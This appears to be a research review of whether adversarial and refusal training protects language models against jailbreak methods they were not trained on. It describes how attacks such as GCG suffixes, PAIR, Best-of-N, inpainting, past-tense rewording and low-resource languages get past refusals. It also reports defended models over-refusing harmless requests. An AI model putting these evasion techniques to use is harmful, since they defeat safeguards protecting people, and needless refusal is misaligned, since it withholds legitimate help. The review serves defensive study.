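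This should help with plainly worded requests from a new source, since training can build on a distinction the model already knows. It is less certain to help with requests disguised in a new way. CLIP, the last detector in Fort's table, was pretrained to match pictures with text, and Fort gave it the names of both the normal and the outlier classes. It could recognise the outliers without further training, yet it did worst under attack. An attacker who can change how a model represents an input can also hide a concept the model has learned. A language model may also recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

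### Lessons from image research

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), an early attempt to connect the two fields, gives a reason to distrust apparent robustness to text attacks. It tested the best attacks of the time on cases where a successful adversarial prompt was certain to exist, and they failed to find it. When a language model also accepted images, however, changing the pixels could make it produce toxic text.

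Schwinn and colleagues find the same difficulty with a standard check from image research. Researchers give the attack an unlimited budget, which should make every defended classifier fail. If a classifier doesn't fail, something is wrong with the attack or the evaluation. This check doesn't work for language models, because automatic attacks often fail without a lot of manual work, even with no limit. A low success rate for an attack family left out of training could therefore mean that the training also protects against that family, or only that the attack was weak.

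Schwinn and colleagues propose studying simpler problems alongside realistic ones. For example, researchers could train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. They would then know that a successful prompt exists and could measure how well an attack searches for it. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may miss dangers that appear only in real systems. Four of them also worked on continuous adversarial training, so their criticism is mainly of how researchers measure robustness, not of adversarial training itself.

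Rando and colleagues doubt that the field can measure its progress at all. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average but say resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. In image research, later studies broke more than 50 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer such corrections for language models, because retesting costs much more and many researchers lack the resources or the incentive.

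## Do trained language models resist attack methods absent from their training?

Several research groups have tested the same set of attacks on open models trained in different ways. The groups know roughly what each model trained on, so they can tell which attacks were new to it. The most informative comparison is by Hu and colleagues, who tested their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), alongside four earlier ones.

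They tested two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The behaviours in DAT's training came from a different collection, *HarmBench*. Hu and colleagues attacked each model in five ways:

- GCG adds a string of tokens found by a gradient-guided search.
- PAIR has another language model reword the request repeatedly in light of the target's replies.
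- Best-of-N sends many randomly garbled copies of the request.
- The direct attack sends the plain request many times, because a model's answers vary.
- Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text, to write prompts that fit a given harmful answer.

An automatic judge scored every answer for harm from 0 to 1. An attack succeeded on a behaviour if any answer it elicited scored above 0.5. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, and its last column counts the behaviours on which at least one of the five attacks succeeded.

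| Added training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

### Transfer from embeddings to text

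The results for CAT are good evidence against the pattern reported for images. Its inner search produced only altered embeddings, which nobody can type, yet the trained model resisted several attacks made of real text. GCG's success rate fell from 39% to 4% and Best-of-N's from 99% to 0%. The Best-of-N result is especially strong because the attacker had 1,000 tries at each of 100 behaviours, and the model gave no harmful answer in all 100,000 tries. If each try had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the attack would have succeeded on about 63 of the behaviours.

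LAT, which alters hidden activations as well as embeddings, did about as well on these attacks. The results for CAT on Qwen2.5-14B were similar. GCG's success rate fell from 92% to 9%, and Best-of-N's fell from 98% to 11%.

Transfer may have been better than for images because of the perturbation set. A pixel budget keeps heavily blurred pictures out of training, but CAT had no distance limit here, so its search could in principle move a request to the embeddings of any other text with the same number of tokens. The search tries only a few points in that space, but the regions that real attacks reach are not excluded.

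Protection from circuit breakers transferred less evenly across attacks. Circuit breakers cut the success rates of GCG and PAIR about as much as CAT did, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 56% of behaviours, and repeating the plain request succeeded on 13%. Training on harmful answers therefore doesn't appear to protect against every disguise of the prompt, at least when an attacker has 1,000 tries.

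PAIR had its lowest success rate against MixAT, but PAIR rewords requests and MixAT had trained on paraphrases, so the attack was not entirely new. Hu and colleagues also tested the version of MixAT that trains on GCG prompts, so GCG's 4% success rate was against a model already trained on that attack. Best-of-N was absent from its training and succeeded on only 2% of behaviours.

### Prompts that resemble ordinary text

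Inpainting succeeded on 77% of behaviours against MixAT and on 88% to 94% against the other three earlier defences, compared with 98% against the original model. On Qwen2.5-14B, it succeeded on 92% against CAT and 75% against MixAT. This fits the pattern in image classifiers, since training that had nearly eliminated some attacks hardly affected another.

Unlike an ordinary language model, a diffusion model can start with the answer and fill in the prompt before it. The resulting prompts tend to resemble text that might naturally come before that answer. Hu and colleagues call these prompts data-specific, because they depend on patterns in written language that most models learn from much the same sources. Hu and colleagues call GCG strings model-specific, because each usually works only on the model it was found on.

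Two measurements support this distinction. Hu and colleagues took prompts from attacks on the original Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models, including versions of Llama-3-8B trained with LAT and circuit breakers. Inpainting prompts worked on these models far more often than GCG or Best-of-N prompts. They were also more varied, with an average similarity of 0.18 between two prompts on a scale where identical texts score 1. The number of tries doesn't explain inpainting's success, since inpainting drew on 1,024 prompts and Best-of-N had 1,000 tries.

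A search around the embeddings of a plain request may never come near these ordinary-sounding prompts. Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT failed for a similar reason, since it relies on model-specific attacks such as GCG. This can only be part of the explanation, because MixAT also trains on paraphrases, which may be why it did better than the other earlier methods. *MixAT* attributes the method's robustness to covering more of the space of attacks. The 77% for inpainting suggests that a fixed list of rewording strategies still covers little of the ordinary language that can draw out a harmful answer.

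DAT lowered inpainting's success rate to 32% on Llama-3-8B and 14% on Qwen2.5-14B. This doesn't show that DAT resists unforeseen attacks, because inpainting also generated its training prompts, though for behaviours from another collection. GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N were absent from DAT's training, and DAT resisted them about as well as CAT, whose search it uses.

The 36% figure for any attack therefore favours DAT. A fair comparison with the earlier methods would need another source of ordinary-sounding prompts that none of the methods had used in training. Hu and colleagues cite past-tense and translated requests as reasons for developing DAT, but their five attacks include neither. Studies that focus on breaking defences also adapt the attack to each defence, and generally report higher success rates than comparisons that use standard attacks.

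### Coverage and inner search

Hu and colleagues explain their results by separating two sources of error in adversarial training. The first is coverage, since the training prompts may be a poor sample of the prompts that lead to harmful answers. The second is the inner search, which may fail to find the worst change near a training prompt. These roughly correspond to the source of inputs, Q, and the set of changes, Ω, although an inpainting prompt changes so much at once that it could belong to either.

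DAT aims to improve coverage by replacing a fixed list of requests with samples from the diffusion model. For a harmful answer y, let q be the distribution of prompts that precede it in natural language and p the distribution of prompts that the diffusion model writes for it. Hu and colleagues prove that

$$\Big|\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q(\cdot\mid y)}\,\ell(x,y)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid y)}\,\ell(x,y)\;\Big|\;\le\;2M\varepsilon$$

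Here ℓ is the loss after the worst allowed change to the prompt, and it must lie between −M and M. The quantity ε is the average total variation distance between q and p, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any group of prompts. If 12% of the natural prompts for each answer are in the past tense but only 2% of the diffusion model's are, and no other group differs by more, then ε is 0.1. If the loss also lies between −1 and 1, the average loss on natural prompts is within 0.2 of the average on the diffusion model's prompts.

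The proof is a reason to want a good generator, but it guarantees little about the trained models. Hu and colleagues did not measure ε. Their training loss can fall without limit, so no finite M applies unless they clip it. They also trained on only the most effective generated prompts, which follow a different distribution from p. The bound concerns an average over natural prompts. GCG strings have almost no probability under q, so a model could fail on all of them with almost no effect on the average.

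An ablation gives more direct evidence for the two sources of error. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the diffusion model's prompts without the inner search. Inpainting then succeeded on 23% of behaviours and Best-of-N on 88%, whereas against CAT inpainting succeeded on 88% and Best-of-N on 0%. DAT combines the prompts with the search and resisted both attacks well, much as ATOM needed both its selected outliers and its inner search. Inpainting succeeded more often against DAT (32%) than against the model trained without the search (23%), but a difference of nine behaviours in 100 could be chance.

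Training on a varied set of ordinary prompts, without the search, also gave some protection against some attacks absent from the training. GCG's optimised strings succeeded against this model 20% of the time, about half the rate for the original model, and PAIR succeeded 13% of the time, the same as against CAT. The training gave hardly any protection against random garbling.

The number of training prompts also mattered. Inpainting succeeded on 54% of the test behaviours when the model trained on one diffusion-written prompt per behaviour, and on 22% when it trained on 16. The main comparison gives 32% for a model that also trained on 16, so separate training runs or settings may account for differences of about ten points. The drop from 54% is larger than that, so it shows that more samples improve protection against a familiar kind of prompt, but not whether they help against an unfamiliar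 one.

### The cost in harmless requests

Some of the added resistance came with over-refusal. The original Llama-3-8B complied with 66.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Compliance fell to 46.4% after CAT or DAT, 45.6% after MixAT and 44.4% after LAT. It was 67.2% with circuit breakers, but their training data included XSTest. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with CAT, 46.4% with DAT and 38.8% with MixAT. Scores on general-knowledge tests changed much less, so over-refusal would not have been apparent from those tests.

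This general caution may account for part of the transfer to GCG and Best-of-N. But over-refusal can't explain DAT's advantage over CAT on inpainting, because the two Llama models complied with exactly the same share of XSTest requests.

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of search steps and the weight on ordinary behaviour. At any given level of compliance, DAT resisted inpainting better than the earlier methods. When they tuned it to comply almost as often as the original model, it was about as robust as the earlier methods were at their much lower compliance. Those methods resisted inpainting poorly, so a developer who keeps compliance that high loses most of DAT's robustness to inpainting.

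### Early tests

Researchers tested training on attack-found text before chat models were common. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue short stories and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. They then paid contractors to write continuations that contained an injury but passed the classifier. They added three kinds of attack-found examples to the training data in turn: texts written by hand, automatic paraphrases of those texts, and rewrites made with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested substitutes.

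After all three rounds, contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The classifier had not simply become stricter, since on ordinary continuations it rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones and missed two of 2,447 injuries both before and after the three rounds.

Training had included both attack methods, so the doubled times measure resistance to familiar attacks. Ziegler and colleagues also tested the classifiers from the intermediate rounds, which had not been trained on any rewrites made with the tool. People using the tool took longer to fool each successive classifier. This is some evidence that resistance transfers to new methods, but the tool only sped up what people had already been doing by hand.

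*HarmBench* provided a wider test in 2024, with 18 attack methods and 33 models. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, a model trained only against GCG, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two Llama 2 chat models. But averaged over a larger set of attacks, both Llama 2 models were more robust than R2D2.

R2D2's robustness transferred to some extent to attacks absent from its training. The R2D2 model was more robust to every attack in the test than Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training. The improvement was smaller for PAIR and two other methods in which a language model writes the prompts. The researchers concluded that adversarial training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

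### What the search adds to refusal training

Any extra training on refusals may make a model more robust, so an undefended model is a poor baseline for judging what the search contributes. Yu and colleagues therefore included a model with only plain refusal training in their tests of ReFAT. The table gives attack success rates for Mistral-7B, averaged over three automatic judges. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts, and the human-written attacks use a fixed set of templates.

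| Added training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% |
| R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% |
| CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% |

Plain refusal training accounts for most of the improvement against human-written templates but very little of the improvement against GCG. Compared with that baseline, R2D2 lowered GCG's success rate by 35 points, AutoDAN's by 23 and PAIR's by only four, and it did slightly worse against the templates. CAT had no effect on PAIR's success rate. On this model, training with an inner search protected against GCG, which the search used or resembled, and against AutoDAN, another automatic search. It gave little or no protection against PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewording the request.

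The other two models in the test fit the pattern less well. Compared with plain refusal training, CAT roughly halved PAIR's success rate, from 29.5% to 14.8% on Gemma-7B and from 29.1% to 16.1% on Llama-3-8B, though GCG's rate fell further on both. On Llama-3-8B, R2D2 still let GCG, the attack it trains against, succeed 22.5% of the time, so its weak transfer to other attacks there may only reflect weak training.

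For all three models, PAIR succeeded least often against the version trained with ReFAT, although ReFAT runs no search for attacks and only removes the refusal feature during training. If attacks that look different all work by suppressing that feature, training with it removed can cover attacks that developers have not seen. That would be an exception to the pattern in image classifiers, and it would depend on new attacks continuing to suppress the same feature.

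Some of ReFAT's remaining failures occurred when GCG found strings that led the trained Llama-3-8B to answer in another language or in very informal English, where it was less careful. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal feature using harmless instructions unlike such text, and they recommend using more varied language.

Coalson and Hong ran six attacks against five models, optimising GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR separately for each trained model. CAT was again least reliable against PAIR. On Llama-3-8B, CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 17.5% to 1.0% but PAIR's only from 18.5% to 15.5%. On Llama-2-7B, PAIR's rate rose from 11% to 31%. The CAT version of Llama-3-8B answered only 18% of XSTest requests, down from 98%, so even severe over-refusal did not protect it from PAIR.

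LAT on Qwen2.5-14B is a clear counterexample to the pattern. The average success rate of the six attacks, none of which LAT had trained on, fell from 28.5% to 0.6%, and no single attack exceeded 2.5%. The rate for FlipAttack, which changes the order of the words in a request, fell from 61% to zero. The model still answered 86% of XSTest requests, down from 94%, and this small increase in over-refusal can't account for the result. However, the six attacks did not include Inpainting, which had succeeded on 94% of behaviours against LAT on Llama-3-8B.

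Coalson and Hong's own method removes several refusal directions from a model and trains it to refuse without them. Attacks had the lowest average success rate against this method, 1.6% across all models and attacks. The average for LAT was 2.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On Gemma-2-9B with Coalson and Hong's method, FlipAttack succeeded 21.5% of the time, while each of the other five attacks succeeded 3% of the time or less. An average can therefore hide a weakness to one attack, as it did for ATOM's different sources of outliers.

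The measured rates also depend on the test. Three groups used PAIR to attack what appears to be the same released LAT-trained Llama-3-8B. The attack succeeded 5.5% of the time for Coalson and Hong, 15% for Hu and colleagues, and 20.7% for Yu and colleagues. The groups used different behaviours, judges and PAIR settings, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

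### Longer suffixes

An attack can also go beyond a model's training by being larger than the training attacks of the same type. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied this for attacks that add a suffix, a string of tokens after the request. They trained five models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them on suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens.

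They first analysed a much simpler model, a single linear attention layer that learns a regression from examples in its prompt. The attacker alters extra examples at the end, each within a fixed distance. For this model, they prove an upper bound on the error that contains the term

$$N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^{2}}{M_{\text{train}}^{4}}$$

where N is the number of unaltered examples, and M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered examples in training and in the attack. If the attack grows from 30 altered examples to 120, the numerator becomes 16 times as large. Doubling the number in training also makes the denominator 16 times as large, so the term stays the same. Training length therefore needs to grow only with the square root of attack length.

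The experiments supported the relationship for GCG, although a regression model differs greatly from a chat model and an upper bound need not follow the actual error. The ratio of the square root of the test length to the training length correlated with attack success on all five chat models, with coefficients above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120 tokens. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

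Protection was less predictable against attack methods other than GCG, the one used in training. For two other ways of finding suffixes, attack success followed the same ratio on only some models. On the rest, attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time after training. Two more suffix attacks almost never worked on the GCG-trained models. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on one attack may not generalise well to all others.

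They also tried two attacks that use no suffix, DeepInception and PAIR. DeepInception wraps the request in layers of fiction. After training with 20-token suffixes, its success rate fell from 76% to zero on Vicuna-7B and from 89% to zero on Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to between 42% and 55% on Vicuna-7B and from 71% to between 17% and 26% on Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the length of the training suffixes. Training with longer suffixes did not consistently improve resistance to PAIR.

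Both attacks were absent from training, so novelty alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. PAIR may still succeed in so many of these tests because it can try another wording after a refusal, while DeepInception relies on a fixed fictional frame. Over-refusal may also have contributed to the zeros for DeepInception. Fu and colleagues checked usefulness by comparing the trained models' answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older model, which would not show whether the trained models had begun to refuse harmless fiction.

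### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models might generalise better from the same training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mainly with classifiers built from language models for tasks such as detecting spam. Their Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, they did not need a judge to decide whether an attack had worked.

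In each round of training, the researchers attacked 200 examples with GCG, added them to a pool and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. Training on GCG protected classifiers of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix one token at a time. Training on random suffixes gave poor protection against GCG. The attack's success rate against small classifiers fell from above 95% to below 75%, and large ones benefited even less.

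Howe and colleagues' most controlled test kept the same attack method, GCG, and changed only where the attack string went. Training had always placed it at the end of the text. When they inserted it 90% of the way through, the large classifiers kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved slowly with training or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no size of classifier resisted it reliably. They ran the test at the beginning only once because of its cost, but the loss of most of the protection closely resembles the pattern in image classifiers.

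Model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. Before adversarial training, larger classifiers were more robust on some tasks and less robust on others. *HarmBench* likewise found no relationship between size and robustness within six families of chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, though robustness differed greatly between families. Size seems to help by letting models learn more from each attacked example. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but more computation in total.

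Howe and colleagues also found that when a defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate on spam detection by less than doubling its own. This held at every model size they studied, but the attacker's advantage shrank as the classifiers grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it. Defenders did worse in this comparison when the attack method or the position of its string had not appeared in training.

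## Do trained language models refuse harmful requests worded in ways training did not cover?

A harmful request can sometimes get past a language model just because it is worded in a way that refusal training did not include, even if nobody has searched for a weakness in the model. The closest parallel for an image classifier is an unaltered outlier from a new source, such as a photograph of a mailbox for a classifier trained only on photographs of food.

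### Requests in the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench as a question about the past. They tried 20 rewordings per request and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. They repeated the test in the future tense. The table gives attack success rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

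| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The 20 tries account for only part of the increase, since the first rewording alone worked on GPT-4o for 57% of requests. R2D2's developers had trained it against GCG, but that training evidently did little to protect it against past-tense wording. How badly R2D2 did depends on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, past-tense rewordings worked for 56% of requests.

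Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried GCG strings that JailbreakBench's developers had optimised on a different model, Vicuna. According to the Llama judge, those strings worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording worked for 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o was much better at resisting the well-known attack but worse at resisting the unfamiliar wording. This resembles the pattern in image classifiers, although OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained GPT-4o on such strings.

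They then tried to fix GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with the same refusal. They mixed these examples with ordinary conversations in different proportions and tested the fine-tuned models on the other 50 requests.

| Past-tense refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
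| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair also worked on requests that were not in the training data, so the model had learned something about past-tense requests in general. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion already knew about the weakness when they chose the training examples, and they don't report testing the repaired models on another form, such as the future tense. Developers can apparently train a model to refuse harmful requests in a form they anticipate, but it remains unclear whether this helps with the next form. The harmless requests matched the harmful ones by topic, and the researchers did not separately check innocent questions about history, which this training seems most likely to affect.

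Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the main cause is that past-tense requests lie outside the examples used for refusal training. They suggest the future tense had a smaller effect because training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or because models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The attack worked nearly every time on requests about hacking and fraud. It worked less often on harassment and sexual content, where single words tend to reveal that a request is harmful, so the models may have relied partly on such words.

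### Ordinary questions on the same subject

Changing a request's tense keeps most of its wording. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) went further by testing ordinary questions related in meaning to a refused one. They had language models write questions that a harmful answer would naturally fit, without telling the models to get round a refusal. The inpainting attack in Hu and colleagues' comparison also works backwards from an answer.

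Addepalli and colleagues tried about 1,000 related questions for each JailbreakBench request and, as a baseline, about 1,000 paraphrases. On an early 2024 version of GPT-4, at least one related question succeeded for 82% of requests, while at least one paraphrase succeeded for 41%. GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests when asked once, but for 89 of them, at least one related question drew an answer that the judge called harmful.

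Trying 1,000 questions per request makes GPT-4o look worse than it would to someone asking only one, since an average of only 36 succeeded. It also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless answers would report at least one success for about 95% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Counts that require more successes are more reliable. At least ten questions succeeded for 68% of requests, and at least 100 for 8%. The judge also assessed each answer against the new question, so a successful answer may not have answered the original request.

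GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 29% of the original requests outright, and Addepalli and colleagues suspect that newer models such as GPT-4o were trained on these requests. Out of 1,000 paraphrases, an average of 264 worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22 on GPT-4o, a fall of over 90%. For related questions, the number fell from 123 to 36, or about 70%. If they are right, training protected GPT-4o best against wordings close to the requests it had seen. The two models also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

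Filters for strange text do little to stop the related questions. Three defences that rely on attack prompts being unnatural or fragile cut the success rate of a leading search-based attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 93% to 11% or less. Against the same defences, the related questions still succeeded for 82% to 88% of requests, down from 95%.

Training on attack-found prompts may not expose a model to enough of the variety in ordinary wording. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea, without harmful content, on models that answer questions about a passage. They randomly assigned paid workers either to write questions in the usual way or to write questions that would fool a model, with a bonus for each success. They then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group, about the same passages.

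The adversarial questions usually helped on test sets that other researchers had built by fooling models. On three such sets, the model RoBERTa gave the exact answer 6 to 9 points more often after training on questions that had fooled another model, BERT, than after training on standard questions. On nine of 12 datasets from other sources, however, BERT did significantly better after training on standard questions, by more than ten points on six of them. Adding the original training data to both kinds of question narrowed the gap.

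The workers who wrote questions to fool BERT had probably learned to avoid the kinds it answered well. Of 1,130 questions that fooled it, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 of 1,130 standard questions. Collections of attack-found prompts could be skewed in the same way, towards whatever attackers find easiest, and leave out much of the ordinary wording that a model will receive.

### Newer models and longer conversations

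Some recent models seem to resist simple rewording better than earlier ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested persuasive rewordings, each sent once, without search or feedback from the model. The rewordings succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges voted that it was. The closest figure from 2024 is the 57% for first attempts on GPT-4o, but that test used a different kind of rewording, different requests and different judges. Persuasion was also a known technique by 2026, so Anthropic may have trained against it.

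Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, so the improvement is not steady across releases. An adaptive search through many rewordings succeeded in 8.75% of attempts on Fable 5.1, barely more than persuasion without search. Past-tense rewording still drew harmful output from the multimodal models in *PAST2HARM* (2026). Mechanically changing the verbs worked much less well than having a language model reword the request, so tense is probably only part of the weakness.

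In a long conversation, a user can change the wording of a request step by step. *ADVERSA* (2026) used an automated attacker to hold five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 conversations produced a harmful answer, three of them in the first reply. In the fourth, the attacker changed its approach after GPT-5.2 refused, and succeeded in the second round. Fifteen conversations are too few to rank the models or to rule out an effect of length, but length can't explain failures in the first reply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had similarly pointed out that an earlier multi-turn attack sometimes ended with a past-tense question that might have worked by itself.

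### Other languages

Andriushchenko and Flammarion cited studies in which safety training in English carried over to other languages. They suggested that a model represents the same idea similarly across languages but differently across tenses, though they did not test this explanation.

Some evidence supports the claim about languages. Wang and colleagues (2025), as described in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), found that a refusal direction computed in one language also controlled refusal in others. However, only one of their 14 languages, Yoruba, was truly low-resource, meaning that little training text is available. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) cites earlier evidence that translating requests into low-resource languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards. In *LSR* (2026), models refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in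 four West African languages. Transfer across languages therefore seems to depend on how much of a language the model has learned.

A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to give a harmful answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared English with six other languages. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages. However, genuine refusals made up 70.1% of the harmless answers in English and only 23.3% to 60.8% in the other six languages. Many of the remaining harmless answers were misunderstandings or unusable text.

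The same small models could identify the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the lower-resource languages. Larger models understood more, and refusal remained their most common kind of harmless answer in every language. A small model that seems safe in a language it barely understands could therefore start giving harmful answers as it learns the language, unless it also gets better at refusing.

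### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may answer a harmful request it understands either because the wording hides the harm or because the model represents the request as harmful but fails to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of both in three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

They measured hidden activations at two places, the last token of the user's request and the last of the fixed markers that follow every request. At each place they computed the score

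$$\Delta=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos(h_l,\mu_l^{+})-\cos(h_l,\mu_l^{-})\Big]$$

where h_l is the activation in layer l and L is the number of layers. At the end of the request, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, so the result is a harm score. After the markers, they are the averages for refused and accepted requests, which gives a refusal score. Suppose the two cosines average 0.7 and 0.4 at the end of a request, and 0.3 and 0.5 after the markers. The harm score is 0.3 and the refusal score is −0.2, so the model represents the request as harmful but is likely to answer it.

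Many of the harmful requests that Llama-2-7B answered had a positive harm score, while harmless requests that it wrongly refused tended to have a negative one. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two scores measure different things by asking the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the models' activations as they processed the question tended to change the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no. This is better evidence than the scores alone because it shows that the two directions affect the models' answers differently.

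GCG strings and human-written templates generally lowered the refusal score, while the harm score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harm score negative. Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a detector, Latent Guard, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. Among prompts that had already got past the models, it caught 91% to 100% of those with GCG strings but 41.6% to 75.0% of the persuasive ones. Llama Guard 3, an external filter, caught at most 17.8% of the persuasive prompts. A harmful request in ordinary language can therefore fail to register as harmful in a model's own representation, and an external filter can miss it too.

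In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also found separate features for harm and refusal. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features in Llama-3.1-8B, activity in the refusal features fell by 51%, so the harm features normally help trigger refusal.

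They then compared disguised requests that the models had answered with plainly worded versions that the models had refused. In Llama, the disguise lowered the refusal features by 40% and the harm features by 10%. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, it lowered the refusal features by 73% and the harm features by 49%. The problem in Llama was therefore mainly a failure to refuse, while Gemma also lost much of the harm signal.

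In a further test, Yeo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones. On Llama, the probe appears to have classified nearly all disguised harmful requests as harmful, even though the model had answered them. Its reported score was 97% on new plain harmful requests and only 3% on the disguised ones, but Yeo and colleagues wanted a probe that would follow the model's refusals, and they seem to have counted "harmless" as the correct label for a disguised request.

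Even on that reading, the probe's result is weak evidence that Llama recognised the harm. As Yeo and colleagues describe it, the test contained only harmful requests, so a probe could get the same result by calling everything harmful. Their random baseline did almost that, scoring 99% and 1%. A probe that used only the refusal features scored 83% and 66%, which fits the finding that successful disguises suppress those features.

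The past-tense results are harder to classify. The o1 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and summaries of this reasoning often noted that a past-tense request might be harmful. The models then answered because the question was about history. They may have identified the harm but failed to refuse, or they may have treated historical information as acceptable, which would be a question of what the developer chooses to allow.

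### What each failure requires of training

When a wording hides the harm in a request, developers need to train the model on more wordings of that kind, as in the past-tense repair. Latent Guard would miss many of the same requests because it relies on the harm score, which the wording lowers. ReFAT, which trains the model to refuse without its usual refusal feature, may also help less, because the model still needs some other sign that the request is harmful.

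When a model represents a request as harmful but answers anyway, training it on one wording after another fixes the problem slowly. Strengthening the link between that representation and refusal could cover many wordings at once, including some that developers have not thought of. ReFAT and a similar method by Coalson and Hong may do this. A detector can also use the representation of harm directly. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models accepted new harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed.

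A harmful answer looks the same whichever failure produced it, so developers have to examine a model's activations to choose between these remedies. The cause may vary by model and language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes failures in low-resource languages to a missing refusal, as its title indicates, whereas the small models in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* often could not identify what the user wanted. For such models, extra refusal examples might only teach them to refuse anything in that language. They need to learn the language and how to refuse harmful requests in it at the same time, because better comprehension alone would make their harmful answers more useful.

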